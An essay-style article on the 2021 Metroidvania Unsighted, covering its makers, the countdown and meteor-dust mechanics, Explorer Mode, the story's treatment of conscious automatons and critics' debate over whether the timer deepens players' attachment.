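# Unsighted (2021): machine minds and mortality in a video game

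## The game, its makers and the rules of its countdown

Unsighted is an action-adventure video game by the Brazilian team Studio Pixel Punk. Humble Games published it on 30 September 2021 for Windows, Nintendo Switch, PlayStation 4 and the Xbox consoles. The player controls Alma, a fighting robot in a ruined city where the robots are running out of the substance that keeps them conscious. The game shows how many hours nearly every character has left, and the one item that adds hours is scarce.

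The game is a Metroidvania, a genre named after two older series, Metroid and Castlevania. The player explores one connected map, passes ledges and gaps that are out of reach, and returns to them later with the right tool. One of these tools in Unsighted is the hookshot, a grappling hook that pulls Alma over gaps. The player sees the city from above and fights in real time with swords, axes and guns. A well-timed parry stuns an enemy and leaves it open to heavy damage. The genre rewards exploration off the main path, so a time limit is an unusual feature for it.

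Fernanda Dias and Tiani Pixel founded the studio in 2017, and Unsighted was their first project together. Dias worked on design, code, writing and music, while Pixel wrote code, laid out the levels and drew the art. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Unsighted's timer-free Explorer mode is a totally valid way to play*, they made everything in the game from scratch. In an interview for the magazine Edge (Pocketmags' *The Making of... Unsighted*), Pixel recalled that she had studied architecture, dropped out to teach herself the Unity game engine, and then spent two unhappy years on mobile and advertising games. She was posting her own prototypes online when Facebook suggested Dias to her as a friend. In March 2024 the pair announced that they were working on a second game, a 3D Metroidvania called Abyss X Zero.

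### The premise

Before the story begins, a crystal meteor crashes into the city of Arcadia. It carries Anima, a substance that gives consciousness to the city's robots, or automatons. The humans flee, except for one scientist, Dr. Zeferina, who helps the automatons and takes five shards of the meteor to study. When the other humans return, war breaks out, and the humans seal the meteor beneath a building called the Crater Tower. This cuts off the supply of Anima, so each automaton has only what is left in their body. An automaton who runs out goes "unsighted", a word the makers use to mean "missing". The body still works, but the self is gone and the automaton attacks others.

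Alma is an experimental combat automaton designed by Zeferina. She wakes in the laboratory without her memories, which gradually return in flashbacks, many of them about Raquel, her missing lover. She must collect the five shards and forge them into a weapon strong enough to beat whatever guards the meteor. Each shard lies at the end of a dungeon, a self-contained stretch of traps and puzzles. Iris, a small flying robot, accompanies her and gives directions and hints.

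### How the countdown runs

The clock starts when the prologue ends. From then on, Alma and the non-player characters lose hours, even the automatons she has yet to find. Humble Games warns buyers on Xbox's *UNSIGHTED* page that important characters may go unsighted before the player meets them.

Players can easily check how long everyone has left. A character's remaining time appears beneath their name in conversation, as Jody Macgregor described in PC Gamer's *The constantly ticking death clock in anime metroidvania Unsighted may be stressful*, and a contacts menu lists the hours left for everyone Alma has met. Alma's own hours appear each time she enters a new screen of the map, according to RPG Site's *Unsighted Review*. Goomba Stomp's *Unsighted Beautifully Asks Players to Make the Most of Their Time* notes that a message also appears when a character drops below 24 hours.

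Characters start with quite different amounts of time. Two days after release, a prospective player asked on the Steam store's forum how strict the time limit was (Alex, 2021, *Game looks fun, worried about the time limit*). A developer answered that Alma has a fairly generous amount of time, that some other characters have little, and that saving everybody on a first playthrough would be very difficult.

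The clock stops during dialogue, menus, cutscenes, the change from one screen to the next, and optional fishing. It also stops for Alma and Iris in the final dungeon, according to the volunteer-written wiki TV Tropes, so neither can run out of time there. Mento, in *Indie Game of the Week 324*, found that time speeds up whenever Alma dies and during certain activities. One of these may be letting a pet dog sleep, which uses up three hours according to TV Tropes. Goomba Stomp's reviewer thought that moving between screens could use up an hour, which seems to contradict Macgregor's list of pauses. The time probably passes while the player walks across a screen, and the player notices the loss when the next screen shows the new figure.

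When a character's countdown reaches zero, they turn hostile and attack, and Alma has to kill them. Whatever they sold or taught is lost, along with any side story they were part of. This rarely makes the game unwinnable, because the makers included substitutes. The blacksmith BB42 has a brother, BB43, who is also a blacksmith, and Alma can craft many goods herself. But according to TV Tropes, some substitutes carry less stock, and none offer the special rewards that the original shopkeepers give to a friend.

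Alma can run out of time too, though reviewers disagreed about this. The developer who answered Alex counted her among the characters who go unsighted when their time is up, and RPG Site's reviewer warned that a player who takes too long fails. In RPGFan's *UNSIGHTED* (2021), Jerry Williams wrongly told readers that the timers kill only non-player characters.

The real-time length of an in-game hour is less certain. Williams published the only estimate in print on 28 September 2021. He thought an hour lasted longer than a minute and no more than ten, but he was unsure. Four days later the studio slowed the clock slightly, so an hour in the current version lasts a little longer than it did when he wrote. Vice's *Why COVID-19 Convinced a Developer to Make Their Game More Accessible*, published in January 2021, months before the game's release, describes a limit of 25 hours on a real-time clock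 in the corner of the screen. Reviewers of the finished game describe in-game hours instead.

### Meteor dust and what it costs

Meteor dust is the main way to extend an automaton's countdown. Chests around the map contain a limited amount of it, and each dose adds 24 hours for one automaton, who can be Alma herself.

During his playthrough, Macgregor met an automaton with 579 hours left. Soon afterwards he met Teresa, who looks like an old woman and farms cogs (small devices that give Alma temporary powers). She had 23 hours left. A dose adds 24 hours, which would slightly more than double Teresa's remaining time but increase the other automaton's by about 4%.

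The gap grows when the hours are converted to playing time. By Williams's estimate, Teresa has between 23 minutes and 3 hours 50 minutes, while the other automaton has at least 9 hours 39 minutes. Macgregor finished the story in just over seven hours. Unless Alma dies very often, the other automaton will probably outlast a playthrough of that length without help, so any dust given to them would probably be wasted. Teresa is likely to need several doses. She had gone unsighted by the end of Macgregor's first run, as had a shopkeeper, an inventor and a travelling merchant.

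A gift of dust gives a character more time and raises their affection for Alma. Game Informer's *Unsighted Review* reports that affection brings discounts and opens side missions. The extra time matters most to characters who are closest to zero and likely to run out before the end, but some of the best rewards come from characters who hardly need it. TV Tropes lists Ariel and Clara as unlikely to run out in an ordinary playthrough. Giving Ariel three doses earns a sword that combines fire, ice and lightning, and giving Clara three earns a chip that doubles the effect of dust, but only on Alma.

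Dust works as money too. Alma heals with syringes, and Vice's *‘Unsighted’ Drops ‘Majora’s Mask’ into an Overwhelming 2D Apocalypse* mentions trading dust for more of them. TV Tropes, the only source for the price, lists an extra syringe at three doses. Those doses would extend somebody's life by 72 hours, enough to take Teresa from 23 hours to 95. But the purchase isn't plainly selfish, because a better-equipped Alma may die less often and finish sooner, which would save hours for everyone. The player has to judge that without knowing how the rest of the game will go.

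Players can also get more time by buying dust from Clara, who extracts it from bolts, the game's currency. Her price rises by 2,000 bolts with each purchase and soon becomes unaffordable. When Alma's hours run low, an automaton who looks like the Grim Reaper offers to kill a character of the player's choice and give her their remaining time. Game Informer's reviewer accepted twice and felt "dirty but relieved." A player who fights this automaton and wins receives ten doses, or 240 hours. One hidden device can reset every countdown, and it leads to the game's fullest ending.

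### Explorer Mode

Players who dislike the countdown can turn on Explorer Mode, which relaxes it and can also make fights easier. Published accounts differ on whether the mode slows the clock or removes it, because the studio changed the mode a week after release.

Before release, the makers described the mode in both ways. According to Vice's January article, it could slow or even stop the timer. In June, BluDummy (2021) complained on the Steam forum, in *Time limit rant*, that a time limit would discourage exploring, and a developer replied that the limit was optional. When pressed for details, the developer explained that the setting disabled the limit for Alma and greatly slowed the other characters' clocks, and that dust gave those characters far more time than usual. They could still go unsighted if the player took a very long time.

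The version reviewers played at launch was close to this. RPG Site's reviewer played with the slowdown on and found that the time limits still existed but no longer mattered. Vice's reviewer turned the mode on late, after losing several characters, and found that it slowed time, gave every character more hours and revived those who had died.

Players have been able to stop the countdown entirely since patch 1.0.6, released on 6 October 2021. GOG DB's *Release Notes for UNSIGHTED*, a copy of the studio's patch notes, records a redesigned Explorer Mode in which players can "completely pause the timers on characters." Later players, including Mento, therefore describe the timers as off.

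The studio eased the ordinary countdown in the same weeks. The 2 October patch that slowed the clock also added six chests of dust and cogs, and the studio added another dust chest on 10 October. Early reviewers therefore played a somewhat harsher game than later players.

Explorer Mode has few drawbacks. In the June thread, the developers said that players can still reach every ending with it, but that switching it on permanently marks the saved game, even if the player later restores the time limit. They also said that the mode was available on the default difficulty, Action Girl, while the harder Robot Apocalypse setting had a stricter limit that players could not remove. RPG Site's reviewer found that the mode blocks a few achievements, including one for finishing very fast.

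### Why the makers built a game around time

Pixel and Dias named the Zelda and Metroid series as obvious models, and Pixel told Edge that Goof Troop, a largely forgotten Disney game from the 1990s, influenced her more than Zelda did. In a 2021 interview with Screen Rant, she credited the idea for the countdown to the first Pikmin, a Nintendo strategy game in which a stranded astronaut has thirty days to repair his ship. Many players disliked that limit, but Pixel thought it made the game special and regretted that other developers were afraid to try anything similar.

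She also complained that in many of the adventure games she grew up with, the world is ending, yet the player can go fishing or run errands for days and nothing happens. Unsighted openly copies those games so that players will notice where it differs. The clearest example is Iris, a deliberate imitation of Navi, the fairy in one of the Zelda games whose constant advice many players found annoying. In Unsighted, the player can ignore Iris at the start and never recruit her, or withhold dust until she leaves.

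The makers gave a more technical reason in an interview with Couture (2021), *UNSIGHTED embraces the catharsis of Metroidvanias though player agency*. They wanted choices to have consequences, so they tied most of the game's other systems to remaining time and to dust. They argued that choosing whom to save would mean little if saving everyone were easy. The design also rewards players for knowing the map. A player who does can buy a fire sword early, burn through obstacles that a newcomer has to solve as puzzles, and skip most of the first two areas after the tutorial. The hours saved can keep other characters going. The pair told Richardson and Wilkerson, in *UNSIGHTED Interview with Studio Pixel Punk’s Tiani and Fernanda*, that choice was the game's main theme and that a world short of time followed naturally from it.

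Because of the pandemic, the team made the game gentler than planned, giving the player more ways to relax and a way to ease the timer. Pixel told Vice that by 2020 she could no longer enjoy punishing games and had gone back to gentle ones such as Harvest Moon, a farming game. The finished game includes fishing, the pastime in Pixel's complaint. The clock stops while the player fishes, so they can fish for as long as they like without using up any character's remaining time. The makers defended such pauses as good pacing, saying that quiet moments give the intense ones more weight in a game this hectic.

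## What the story says a machine mind is and how it ends

In Unsighted, a machine has a mind only while it has Anima. *Nothing is more valuable than time*, Logan Broadley's review for Prima Games, describes the automatons before the meteor fell as "soulless robots" who did what humans told them. Writers disagree about what Anima added. The makers' description on the Microsoft Store calls it sentience (the ability to feel), Giant Bomb calls it sapience (the ability to reason), and PC Gamer's Macgregor calls it free will. Philosophers usually distinguish these, since an animal might feel pain without being able to reason about it, but machines in Arcadia seem to gain and lose them together.

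None of the story's parties appears to doubt that the automatons are conscious. They disagree about what anyone owes to a conscious machine.

### The humans

Some writers say the humans went to war out of fear. David Flynn writes in his Gaming Trend review, *Better, faster, stronger*, that pollution and other disasters had already shrunk the human population, and the survivors feared that machines would replace them. A player writing in Portuguese on the game-rating site Backloggd says people felt cornered when the robots that did their daily chores became conscious, so they started a war and finally sealed the meteor to end that consciousness. Other writers stress what the humans stood to gain. Broadley thinks they wanted to control Anima and find ways for it to benefit humanity, and Kotaku Australia describes Anima as a new energy source that the humans seized.

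These motives imply different attitudes to the automatons. People who fear being replaced must see the automatons as rivals with plans of their own, while people who want Anima for energy may hardly think about them at all. Sealing the meteor serves both aims because it gets rid of the rivals and leaves the humans in control of the Anima supply.

They also used automatons to collect Anima. According to TV Tropes, they captured one named Morgana, wiped her mind and made her an assassin who takes Anima from other automatons. She is the Grim Reaper figure who offers Alma other characters' time.

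TV Tropes reports that Anima turns humans who take it into Dark Spawn, the monsters that attack Alma from the prologue onwards, and that nearly all the humans have changed by the end of the story. The wiki's contributors also think the game hints at cannibalism among the humans in the Crater Tower before they took a serum made from Anima. Broadley mentions the humans' "monstrous creations", which are probably the same creatures, but he doesn't identify them as former people, so TV Tropes is the only source for the transformation.

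If the wiki is right, Anima gives a mind to a machine that lacks one and deforms a human who already has one, so it can't simply be mind in liquid form. It is unclear why its effects differ, or whether a Dark Spawn keeps anything of the person it used to be. The second question has some moral weight, because Alma kills Dark Spawn and uses materials from their bodies to restore the corrupted weapon she forges from the shards.

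### Zeferina and the automatons

Before the game begins, human invaders fatally wounded Dr. Zeferina, the only scientist who had stayed to help the automatons. The player can find her grave east of Gear Village, the automatons' main settlement.

Zeferina's design for Alma is the best evidence of how she thought about machine minds. She set out to build the ultimate combat automaton and modeled it on Raquel, a formidable warrior. But according to TV Tropes, she picked Raquel for her empathy rather than her fighting, and Alma eventually learns that Zeferina wanted her to be more than a weapon. Zeferina still gave Alma a job before Alma could have any say in it, though she seems to have hoped that Alma would outgrow it.

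Humans built Raquel as a personal assistant, and she still cares about the people she worked with, who used to tell her their dreams. Since most humans fled after the meteor fell, some of those conversations probably took place before she was conscious. If so, a machine's records later became memories that mattered to her. Raquel was cold towards Alma at first, and TV Tropes suggests she was afraid that her successor would make her useless. According to Flynn, humans had much the same fear about automatons in general. Raquel overcame her fear, and she and Alma became lovers.

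The other automatons want fairly ordinary things. According to Broadley, they want to stay alive, let their communities grow and run their own lives. Moosey, in *Moosey's (Not So?) Hidden Gems*, describes Gear Village as a peaceful place full of people trying to live normally. One of them, Tobias, is looking for his lost dogs. He also wants to build himself a better arm, partly so that he can pet them and partly because he dislikes the body he came with. His makers had no reason to ask whether he would like it, because he had no mind when they built him.

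*Unsighted: More Than Another Metroidvania* (2024), an essay on the website Linkcable, points out that some automatons could help their neighbours but refuse unless they get something in return. This arguably makes them more convincing as persons, because they act on their own interests rather than on programmed kindness.

Broadley suspects these minds are still young. Alma plainly has feelings for Raquel, and he thinks she doesn't express them because she doesn't understand love yet. The flashbacks moved him because neither automaton knows how to say what she feels. Alma's amnesia could explain her silence in the present just as well, but not the awkwardness in the flashbacks, which take place before she lost her memory.

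### What going unsighted takes away

An automaton whose Anima runs out can still move and fight. Broadley describes it as a mindless machine whose only purpose is to get more Anima, and Giant Bomb describes it as a feral being incapable of rational thought. The Linkcable essay describes these automatons, the unsighted, as controlled entirely by want, and their condition as worse than death.

These descriptions don't quite fit together. A machine with no mind can behave as though it wants something, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm, but it feels no desire. If the automaton has become such a machine, the person has died and only the friends whom the body attacks experience the horror. The condition could be worse than death for the automaton only if enough of its mind survives to suffer the craving. The makers' phrase on the Microsoft Store, "mindless killing machines", favours the reading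 that the person has died.

An unsighted automaton does not go back to what it was before the meteor. Robots had no minds then either, but they obeyed humans, while the unsighted attack. Anima must therefore leave some lasting change in the body, perhaps a dependence on the substance, which would fit the hunger Broadley describes. The story doesn't seem to explain this change.

Dias explained the word "unsighted" to Rock Paper Shotgun. Automatons who go unsighted are missing from their lives and their communities, she said, "Their minds are gone and you can't see them for who they are." She and Pixel were thinking of how other people see the automatons, not of eyesight. English is not their first language, and they learned only later that the word could also mean "blind", which made them uncomfortable for a while. Both women have visual impairments, and Pixel has since come to like the second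 meaning as one more way the game reflects its makers.

Dias also said that some automatons literally go missing, because they hide as they lose consciousness so that they won't hurt the others. An automaton who does this expects her body to outlast her and feels responsible for what it will do. Hiding is one of the last things she does as herself, and it separates her from her friends at the end. It also suggests that the mind fades gradually, although the player sees only a number that falls to zero.

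### Alma without her memories

According to TV Tropes, the appearance of the Crater Tower left Alma badly damaged, and she lost most of her memories during a long stay in a healing pod. When she wakes, other automatons recognise her and tell her what has happened. Two Dark Spawn attack her at the end of the prologue, and most new players lose that fight. A villager named Vana then rescues her, and the automatons rebuild her in Gear Village.

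After all this, Alma is still a person, and her friends treat her as the same one. An unsighted automaton is no longer anyone, even if its body is undamaged. In this story, a self can survive serious damage to its body and the loss of most of its memories, but it can't survive without Anima.

It is harder to say whether Alma is the same person as before. The philosopher John Locke argued that personal identity reaches back only as far as a person's consciousness of their past, which most readers take to mean memory. By that test, the Alma who wakes in the laboratory is not yet the woman who loved Raquel, but becomes her again as her memories return in flashbacks. The villagers, however, greet her as an old friend straight away.

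Alma's memories come back, so one could argue that she lost only her access to them. Morgana is a better test case because her memories apparently don't return. After the humans wiped her mind, she could give only the letter M as her name. She can still make an offer, accept defeat and help a former enemy, so she is clearly someone, but it is less clear that she is still Morgana.

The same uncertainty applies to the unsighted. More Anima might wake the same person if the memories are still in the body, or a different person if they are gone. TV Tropes treats the person as lost for good, and the player can't find out, because a character whose countdown runs out disappears from the game.

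### The mind inside the meteor

The last party to the dispute, a consciousness inside the meteor called the Anima Essence, appears only at the end. It gave the automatons their minds and now intends to leave, which would make every automaton in Arcadia go unsighted. According to TV Tropes, it wants to leave because humans abused its gifts and it would rather seed life somewhere else. Giant Bomb's contributors write that the meteor gave the automatons sapience "inadvertently", which is hard to reconcile with the Essence's talk of gifts. They may be describing what the characters believe at the start.

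The Essence has some reason to leave. It presumably never promised to stay, and the humans fought a war over Anima and made a serum out of it. But the automatons did none of this. TV Tropes calls the Essence's reaction disproportionate, particularly since nearly all the humans responsible are Dark Spawn by then. Treating a mind as a gift that the giver can take back is also a problem because, unlike someone who loses an ordinary present, an automaton who loses their Anima is no longer there to miss it. Taking it back therefore amounts to killing them. For the automatons, the Essence's departure would have the same result as the humans' blockade.

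Alma fights the Essence and finds Raquel on its side. Raquel summons copies of bosses that Alma has already beaten, and apologises as she does. The apology suggests that she knows what she is doing and can't stop. If so, her condition is the reverse of an unsighted automaton's, because her self is still present but doesn't control her body.

The Essence eventually agrees to stay. The tower starts to collapse, and Alma has a short time to carry Raquel out. Morgana, if Alma has befriended her, uses the last of her power to teleport them both to safety. The lovers kiss, and Iris, if she is still alive, interrupts to introduce herself. Robins Chew's *Battle Across Time Achievement Guide*, a walkthrough based on another player's, confirms that Alma fights a final boss deep in the crater and runs from it with her lover. TV Tropes is the only source for the Essence's motives and for Raquel's part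 in the battle.

A series of slides then shows what became of the survivors. In the ending that PC Gamer's Macgregor reached, the shark-shaped automaton Cleo spent the rest of her life cleaning the waterways, and others rebuilt their village and preserved its history. Iris has been looking for her sister, but both the sister and the person who made them turn out to be dead. If Iris lives, she builds more robots of her own kind and raises a family. Although Alma had saved the source of Anima, the characters Macgregor had lost did not come back.

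### The time portal

A player can undo those losses through a portal hidden beneath the city. According to Chew's guide, Alma has to defeat Morgana, who drops a key card, and use the card in the Crater Tower to reach the blueprint for an Ancient Clock. The clock's four parts (gear, face, hands and pendulum) are in four different areas. Once she has built the clock, she places it in an alcove in the crypt, crosses another stretch of platforms and enters the portal, which takes her back to the first day in Gear Village. She keeps her upgrades, and every countdown starts again. The final boss then has an extra stage.

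Pixel told Oisin Kuhnke in a Eurogamer interview, *The philosophy of Unsighted* (2022), that the makers hid the portal so well because they wanted players to find it by talking to each other. Even Humble Games didn't know about it. Flynn learned of the extra ending only when he read about it online after finishing the game.

Nobody in the story recovers from being unsighted. Alma goes back to a day when the unsighted characters still had Anima and tries to reach the meteor before their Anima runs out. TV Tropes describes the clock as restoring these characters to life, which is true for the player, who gets to see them again. Within the story, the portal prevents their deaths, and whether anyone could bring back a mind that has already gone is left open.

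It also reaches back only to the first day, when Zeferina was already dead and some automatons had already gone unsighted. This may be why the Linkcable essayist says that the secret ending saves "nearly everyone". The essayist found that ending weightier than the usual one in which the hero saves the world, because a player who reaches it has already seen what losing the world is like.

Players often call this the true ending, as Chew and Flynn do, and the publisher's advertising encouraged this. The official blurb, preserved on MobyGames, invites players to master the game over several playthroughs and find "the real catharsis". Pixel told Kuhnke that sorting the story into true and false versions was completely against the makers' vision, and that the true ending is the one the player got. Dias added that nobody needs to see the most complex ending, because chasing it can turn into a frustrating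 urge to consume everything in a game, even for players who were already happy with what they had.

Kuhnke never managed to open the portal and was relieved by Pixel's answer, which also affects how much the portal can undo. If the ending a player reached is the true one, Teresa, the old cog farmer Macgregor lost, is dead in his story, even though another player can go back and save her.

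## Does the countdown make players value the automatons?

Macgregor lost Teresa and came to love the countdown anyway. Moises Taveras, who reviewed the game for Vice, turned on Explorer Mode near the end because he was tired of the countdown. Each played for six or seven hours and admired most of the rest of the game, and each names four characters he lost, including a shopkeeper called Ana. But they disagree about whether a visible deadline makes players care about the automatons or just wears the players out.

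### The case for the countdown

The makers meant saving everyone to be hard, and they told Couture that players choose whom to save whether or not they think about it. Someone who spends hours looking for a better weapon, for example, has in effect decided that the other automatons can wait. They also expected players to fail at first. They said a player can save everyone with some effort, and hoped people would replay the game for "the catharsis of doing better."

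Macgregor nearly switched the time limit off, because he already had enough deadlines in his life. He left it on, and writes in PC Gamer that it changed even small decisions. In a fight, he could wait for the enemy to strike and try a perfect parry, or swing wildly and save a few seconds. When he considered throwing ice grenades into a river to make platforms and explore upstream, he thought of Teresa. He compares the deaths in his playthrough to those in Mass Effect 2, a science-fiction game in which the hero's companions can die on the last mission. The losses hit him hard because they were unscripted and he could trace them to his own choices. He also took some credit for the survivors and for what they achieved in the ending.

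Toby Smethurst and Stef Craps, cited in Scriven's *NPC Empathy* (2024), call this feeling "complicity", a sense of responsibility for what one does in a game world. They argue that it grows out of empathy combined with the power to act. They were writing about The Walking Dead, but the description fits Macgregor well.

Dani Maddox makes a related argument in Siliconera's *Unsighted is a Metroidvania With Loss at Its Core*. Failure in most games of this genre sends the player back to a checkpoint, which Maddox found much less painful than failing to save one particular person. She also points out that players expect a story's main characters to be there at the end, and that the countdown removes this certainty. Kotaku's *The Best Video Games Of 2021 So Far* (2021) likewise praises the "anxiety-inducing" time limit for making the story more pressing.

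But Maddox also writes that death is inevitable no matter how quick and skilled the player is, while the game's makers say it can be avoided. This matters because Macgregor's explanation depends on the deaths being avoidable. If nobody could prevent them, a player might still grieve but would have no reason to feel at fault.

### The case against it

For a few hours, Taveras kept alive most of the characters he had met. Then he lost Ana, who had greeted him kindly when he came back to Gear Village. He visited her shop as her time ran out and saw that she was in distress before she turned, and he writes that it stung. He also lost Cecilia, who had offered to train him; an assistant to the blacksmith Olga; and Cleo, who only wanted to fish in peace.

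He got a notification for every death, and he kept losing people no matter how many fights he won. If a puzzle held him up for a few extra minutes, he felt terrible because somebody was losing that time. He had enjoyed the tension at first, but it came to feel like "a mean-spirited taunt."

Broadley, whose review also appears in PC Invasion, thought the game did an excellent job of making him feel responsible for the automatons. But on some days the pressure made him not want to play, and when he explored he felt he was wasting time. In a side quest about rescuing dogs, he found the dogs cute at first but grew frustrated as the in-game hours went by.

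Judging by his account, Taveras probably got tired partly because he cared about the automatons. A player who didn't care might find the notifications irritating, but would hardly feel terrible about taking a long time on a puzzle. Taveras writes that he was drained most by seeing characters he had met only once or twice "dropping like flies."

Scriven offers a possible explanation for the difference between those characters and Ana. Players know that a non-player character has no mind, so their sympathy is puzzling if empathy means working out what somebody else is experiencing. Scriven proposes that empathy responds to what we can perceive, such as an expression or an action, and that these signs of an experiencing subject can move us even when we know there isn't one. By this account, Ana's visible distress gives a player something to empathise with, while a notification about a near-stranger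 gives very little. Scriven presents the idea as work in progress and doesn't discuss Unsighted, so the application to the game is not Scriven's. The idea implies that a character's words and behaviour have to create an attachment before a countdown can make the player afraid of losing that character.

The sense of fault is also weaker when the player couldn't have known better. Broadley once spent almost an hour retracing his steps after a break, and he complains that the game wrongly told him he could collect the shards in any order. By Williams's rough estimate, an hour of wandering could take 6 to 60 in-game hours from each character, and Teresa had only 23 left when Macgregor met her. A player who lost her this way could fairly blame the game's directions.

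Taveras and Macgregor may also have played different versions of the game. Taveras describes Explorer Mode as it was at launch and Macgregor describes the later version, so Taveras probably faced the harsher original countdown. Some of his fatigue may come from settings that the studio had softened by the time Macgregor's article appeared.

### Iris

Pixel told Screen Rant that Iris, the flying guide, is supposed to be annoying. A player who dislikes her can ignore her, withhold dust, or have Morgana, the reaper-like automaton, take Iris's remaining hours. Pixel said that many players hate this kind of character in other games, and that the makers wanted to see whether they would actually get rid of one.

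According to TV Tropes, Iris's countdown is much shorter than Alma's, so she needs regular doses of dust to stay alive. She asks for it when she runs low, but she understands if Alma needs it more. If Alma gives her enough, she gains the confidence to attack enemies, though she does little damage. In practical terms she takes a lot of dust for little help, yet several players made an effort to keep her alive. Broadley hoarded his dust until she had less than 24 hours left before he began giving it away. Screen Rant's interviewer, who was on a second playthrough, couldn't imagine letting her die.

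Their attachment to Iris probably comes largely from her story, which the player learns gradually from logs about her missing sister. Pixel said that some players had let Iris go unsighted before they found the first log, so they learned who she was only after losing her. This may have made the loss worse for some of them, but it also means that Iris can run out of time before the player has much reason to care about her.

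Taveras wanted to see how stories like Iris's turned out. He writes that the player can work to reunite Iris with her sister, or lose Iris before getting there. Screen Rant's interviewer believed this too, and admitted to having "completely screwed that up" the first time. Dias replied that nobody can reach the sister alive.

So the interviewer had felt guilty about a death the makers scripted. This complicates Macgregor's explanation that losses hurt because they are unscripted and the player's own fault. A loss seems to hurt as long as the player believes this. After several hours with the countdown, players have good reason to assume any death was avoidable, and they may blame themselves for one that wasn't. The scripted death also slightly weakens Taveras's complaint, since the reunion he feared missing doesn't exist.

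### Morgana's offer

When Alma's hours run low, she receives a message from Morgana, who is listed only as "???" and waits in an old cathedral. The possible victims are everyone on Alma's contact list. Iris is too frightened to enter the cathedral, so no friend sees what Alma decides.

The publisher advertised this choice in the store description, which MobyGames reproduces: "save or drain other Automatons of their anima for your survival." As Macgregor explains, the argument for accepting is that Alma is the last automaton still fighting to save the others, and if she runs out of time, they all will. He found little wrong with this reasoning, but accepting still felt wrong to him. Broadley accepted once and felt terrible.

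The offer also rewards killing automatons who are in no danger, which makes it uglier. A player who only wants time gains the most from whoever has the most left. The automaton with 579 hours would give Alma about 25 times as much as Teresa, who has 23. Broadley instead killed what he calls "a lesser character", partly because he was fond of Iris and this left him more dust to spend on her.

Players don't seem to feel the same guilt about dust they keep for themselves. Three doses used for a healing syringe could have given Teresa 72 more hours, while Morgana would take only 23 hours from her. Yet Macgregor, Broadley and Game Informer's reviewer all singled out Morgana's offer as what felt bad. Philosophers have long argued over whether killing is worse than letting die, and these players reacted as though it is. Part of the reason may be that Morgana makes the player choose who loses time.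 When a player buys a syringe, no particular person loses the time, and the player can hope to find more dust later.

The player can also fight her, but few are likely to discover this alone. According to TV Tropes, the player has to accept the offer, look through the list of possible victims, notice that "???" is on it, and choose her twice. Macgregor hints at this when he advises readers to look closely at who appears on the list. TV Tropes criticizes this requirement because a player who is against killing would probably never open the list. Such a player misses the fight and everything that follows from it.

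Players who win get the ten doses of dust (only TV Tropes gives this number), the key card that eventually leads to the time portal, and Morgana's help in the ending. The makers therefore reward players who turn the offer against the person making it.

A player who explores the Crater Tower learns that the humans used Morgana to take Anima from other automatons. Accepting the offer means using her for the same purpose, but most players probably learn her history too late for it to affect their choice.

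### Friends with benefits to offer

Taveras also objected to how the makers distributed the hours. He describes "a vicious hierarchy" in which the main characters have far more hours than characters designed to be expendable. The starting hours are very unequal, but they don't follow importance as closely as he suggests. Iris is beside Alma for most of the story, yet she has one of the more demanding countdowns. Ariel and Clara, who are mainly useful for what they make and sell, are unlikely to run out of time.

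The rewards for giving dust raise a similar worry. The game's makers told Couture that players would save characters "either because you like them or because they will be useful to you." Macgregor wanted to save Teresa because she was a sweet old lady, and the blacksmith BB42 because he upgraded weapons. He also had to choose between a martial artist who teaches parrying and an inventor who needed a few more days to finish an upgrade, and it is hard to say how much that decision depended on liking the characters rather than on their usefulness.

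Some of the rewards make affection look transactional. Vana, the villager who rescues Alma, keeps Zeferina's gun behind glass and won't hand it over until Alma has raised Vana's affection to the maximum. According to TV Tropes, the story gives no apparent reason for this, whereas other villagers at least seem to need time to build what they give. A player who wants the gun has to give Vana dust that another character may need to survive.

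BB43 can take over BB42's work as blacksmith. A player who barely notices the change valued BB42 only for the service, but one who still misses BB42 must be missing something other than the work. It is hard to tell whether that is the character or the special friendship rewards, which players also lose when they lose an original shopkeeper.

Players can care about a character who is also useful to them. Kant objected to treating people merely as means, and most friendships include some favours. A fairer test is whether players keep helping characters who have nothing more to offer. TV Tropes reports that many players keep using dust on such characters long after collecting every reward. That would be good evidence of care, but no one has counted these players. The wiki's contributors are fans who liked the game enough to document it, and they may well be describing themselves and their friends.

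### Playing without the countdown

The makers defended both the countdown and the option to remove it. Pixel told Screen Rant that some players mistake the intentional time limit for a design error, much as early players of Spelunky resented losing their progress each time they died. Dias said they mostly aimed to please the people who would like the game a lot. They told Couture that the premise is very stressful and recommended playing with the timer on "if you can handle it," at least the second time through.

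The developers made Explorer Mode for everyone else. They told Vice that they chose its name to avoid judging the players who wanted it, and that letting players decide how to play is part of what makes games an interactive art. When Rock Paper Shotgun asked about the mode in 2022, Pixel said that they had balanced the game for the default difficulty, with the countdown running, but that they didn't believe in a single intended way to experience a game. The mode was also useful to speedrunners, who like to practise without restrictions.

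The makers built the game around the countdown but accept that some people will enjoy it more without one. In a favourable review on The Fandomentals, the reviewer takes the same view. She found the game stressful but gratifying, and she recommends turning the timers off to readers who have anxiety or who don't want to keep replaying the game until they can save everyone.

Explorer Mode clearly removes some of the stakes, but it is harder to tell whether it removes the meaning. When Taveras turned it on, the characters he had lost came back, so his earlier choices no longer harmed anyone. The time portal also lets players see lost characters again, but they have to fight for it and then do better on the second attempt, whereas with Explorer Mode they only have to change a setting.

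Taveras, on the other hand, turned it on when Iris was close to running out of time, though he felt bad about working against the game. Arguably, the countdown had succeeded by then, since he cared enough about a character to break the rules for her. He reports that he enjoyed the game far more afterwards and wished he had switched sooner. He doesn't report caring more or less about the automatons, and a player can enjoy a game more while having less at stake in it.

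His account is also the closest to a comparison among those published, because he played both with and without the countdown. But he switched only at the end, when he already knew the characters. Macgregor kept the countdown on, so he can't say what he would have felt for Teresa without it. Both articles cover a first playthrough, and the developers promised that players would do better on later ones. Screen Rant's interviewer had started a second playthrough and was more devoted to Iris than before.

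Critics also differ from ordinary players, who can stop when a game makes them miserable. None of these writers cites figures for players in general. Steam publishes the share of players who have earned each achievement, but those numbers would be a poor guide to this question because Explorer Mode blocks a few achievements, and an achievement for saving a character doesn't show whether the player loved her or wanted her discount.

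## Reviews, and what the automatons were taken to stand for

Critics disagreed about the countdown, but most thought Unsighted was very good. Metacritic, which averages professional reviews, gives it 88 out of 100 on Switch and 84 on both PC and Xbox One. OpenCritic, a similar site, gives it an average of 86 and reports that 96% of critics recommend it. OpenCritic's *Unsighted Reviews* ranks the game in the 95th percentile of those the site has scored.

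Game Informer and Nintendo Life gave *Unsighted* 9 out of 10, while Edge, GameSpot, RPG Site and God is a Geek gave it 8. Flynn's 95 out of 100 for Gaming Trend was among the highest scores, and the 3.5 out of 5 in Gayming Magazine's *Unsighted Review* was among the lowest.

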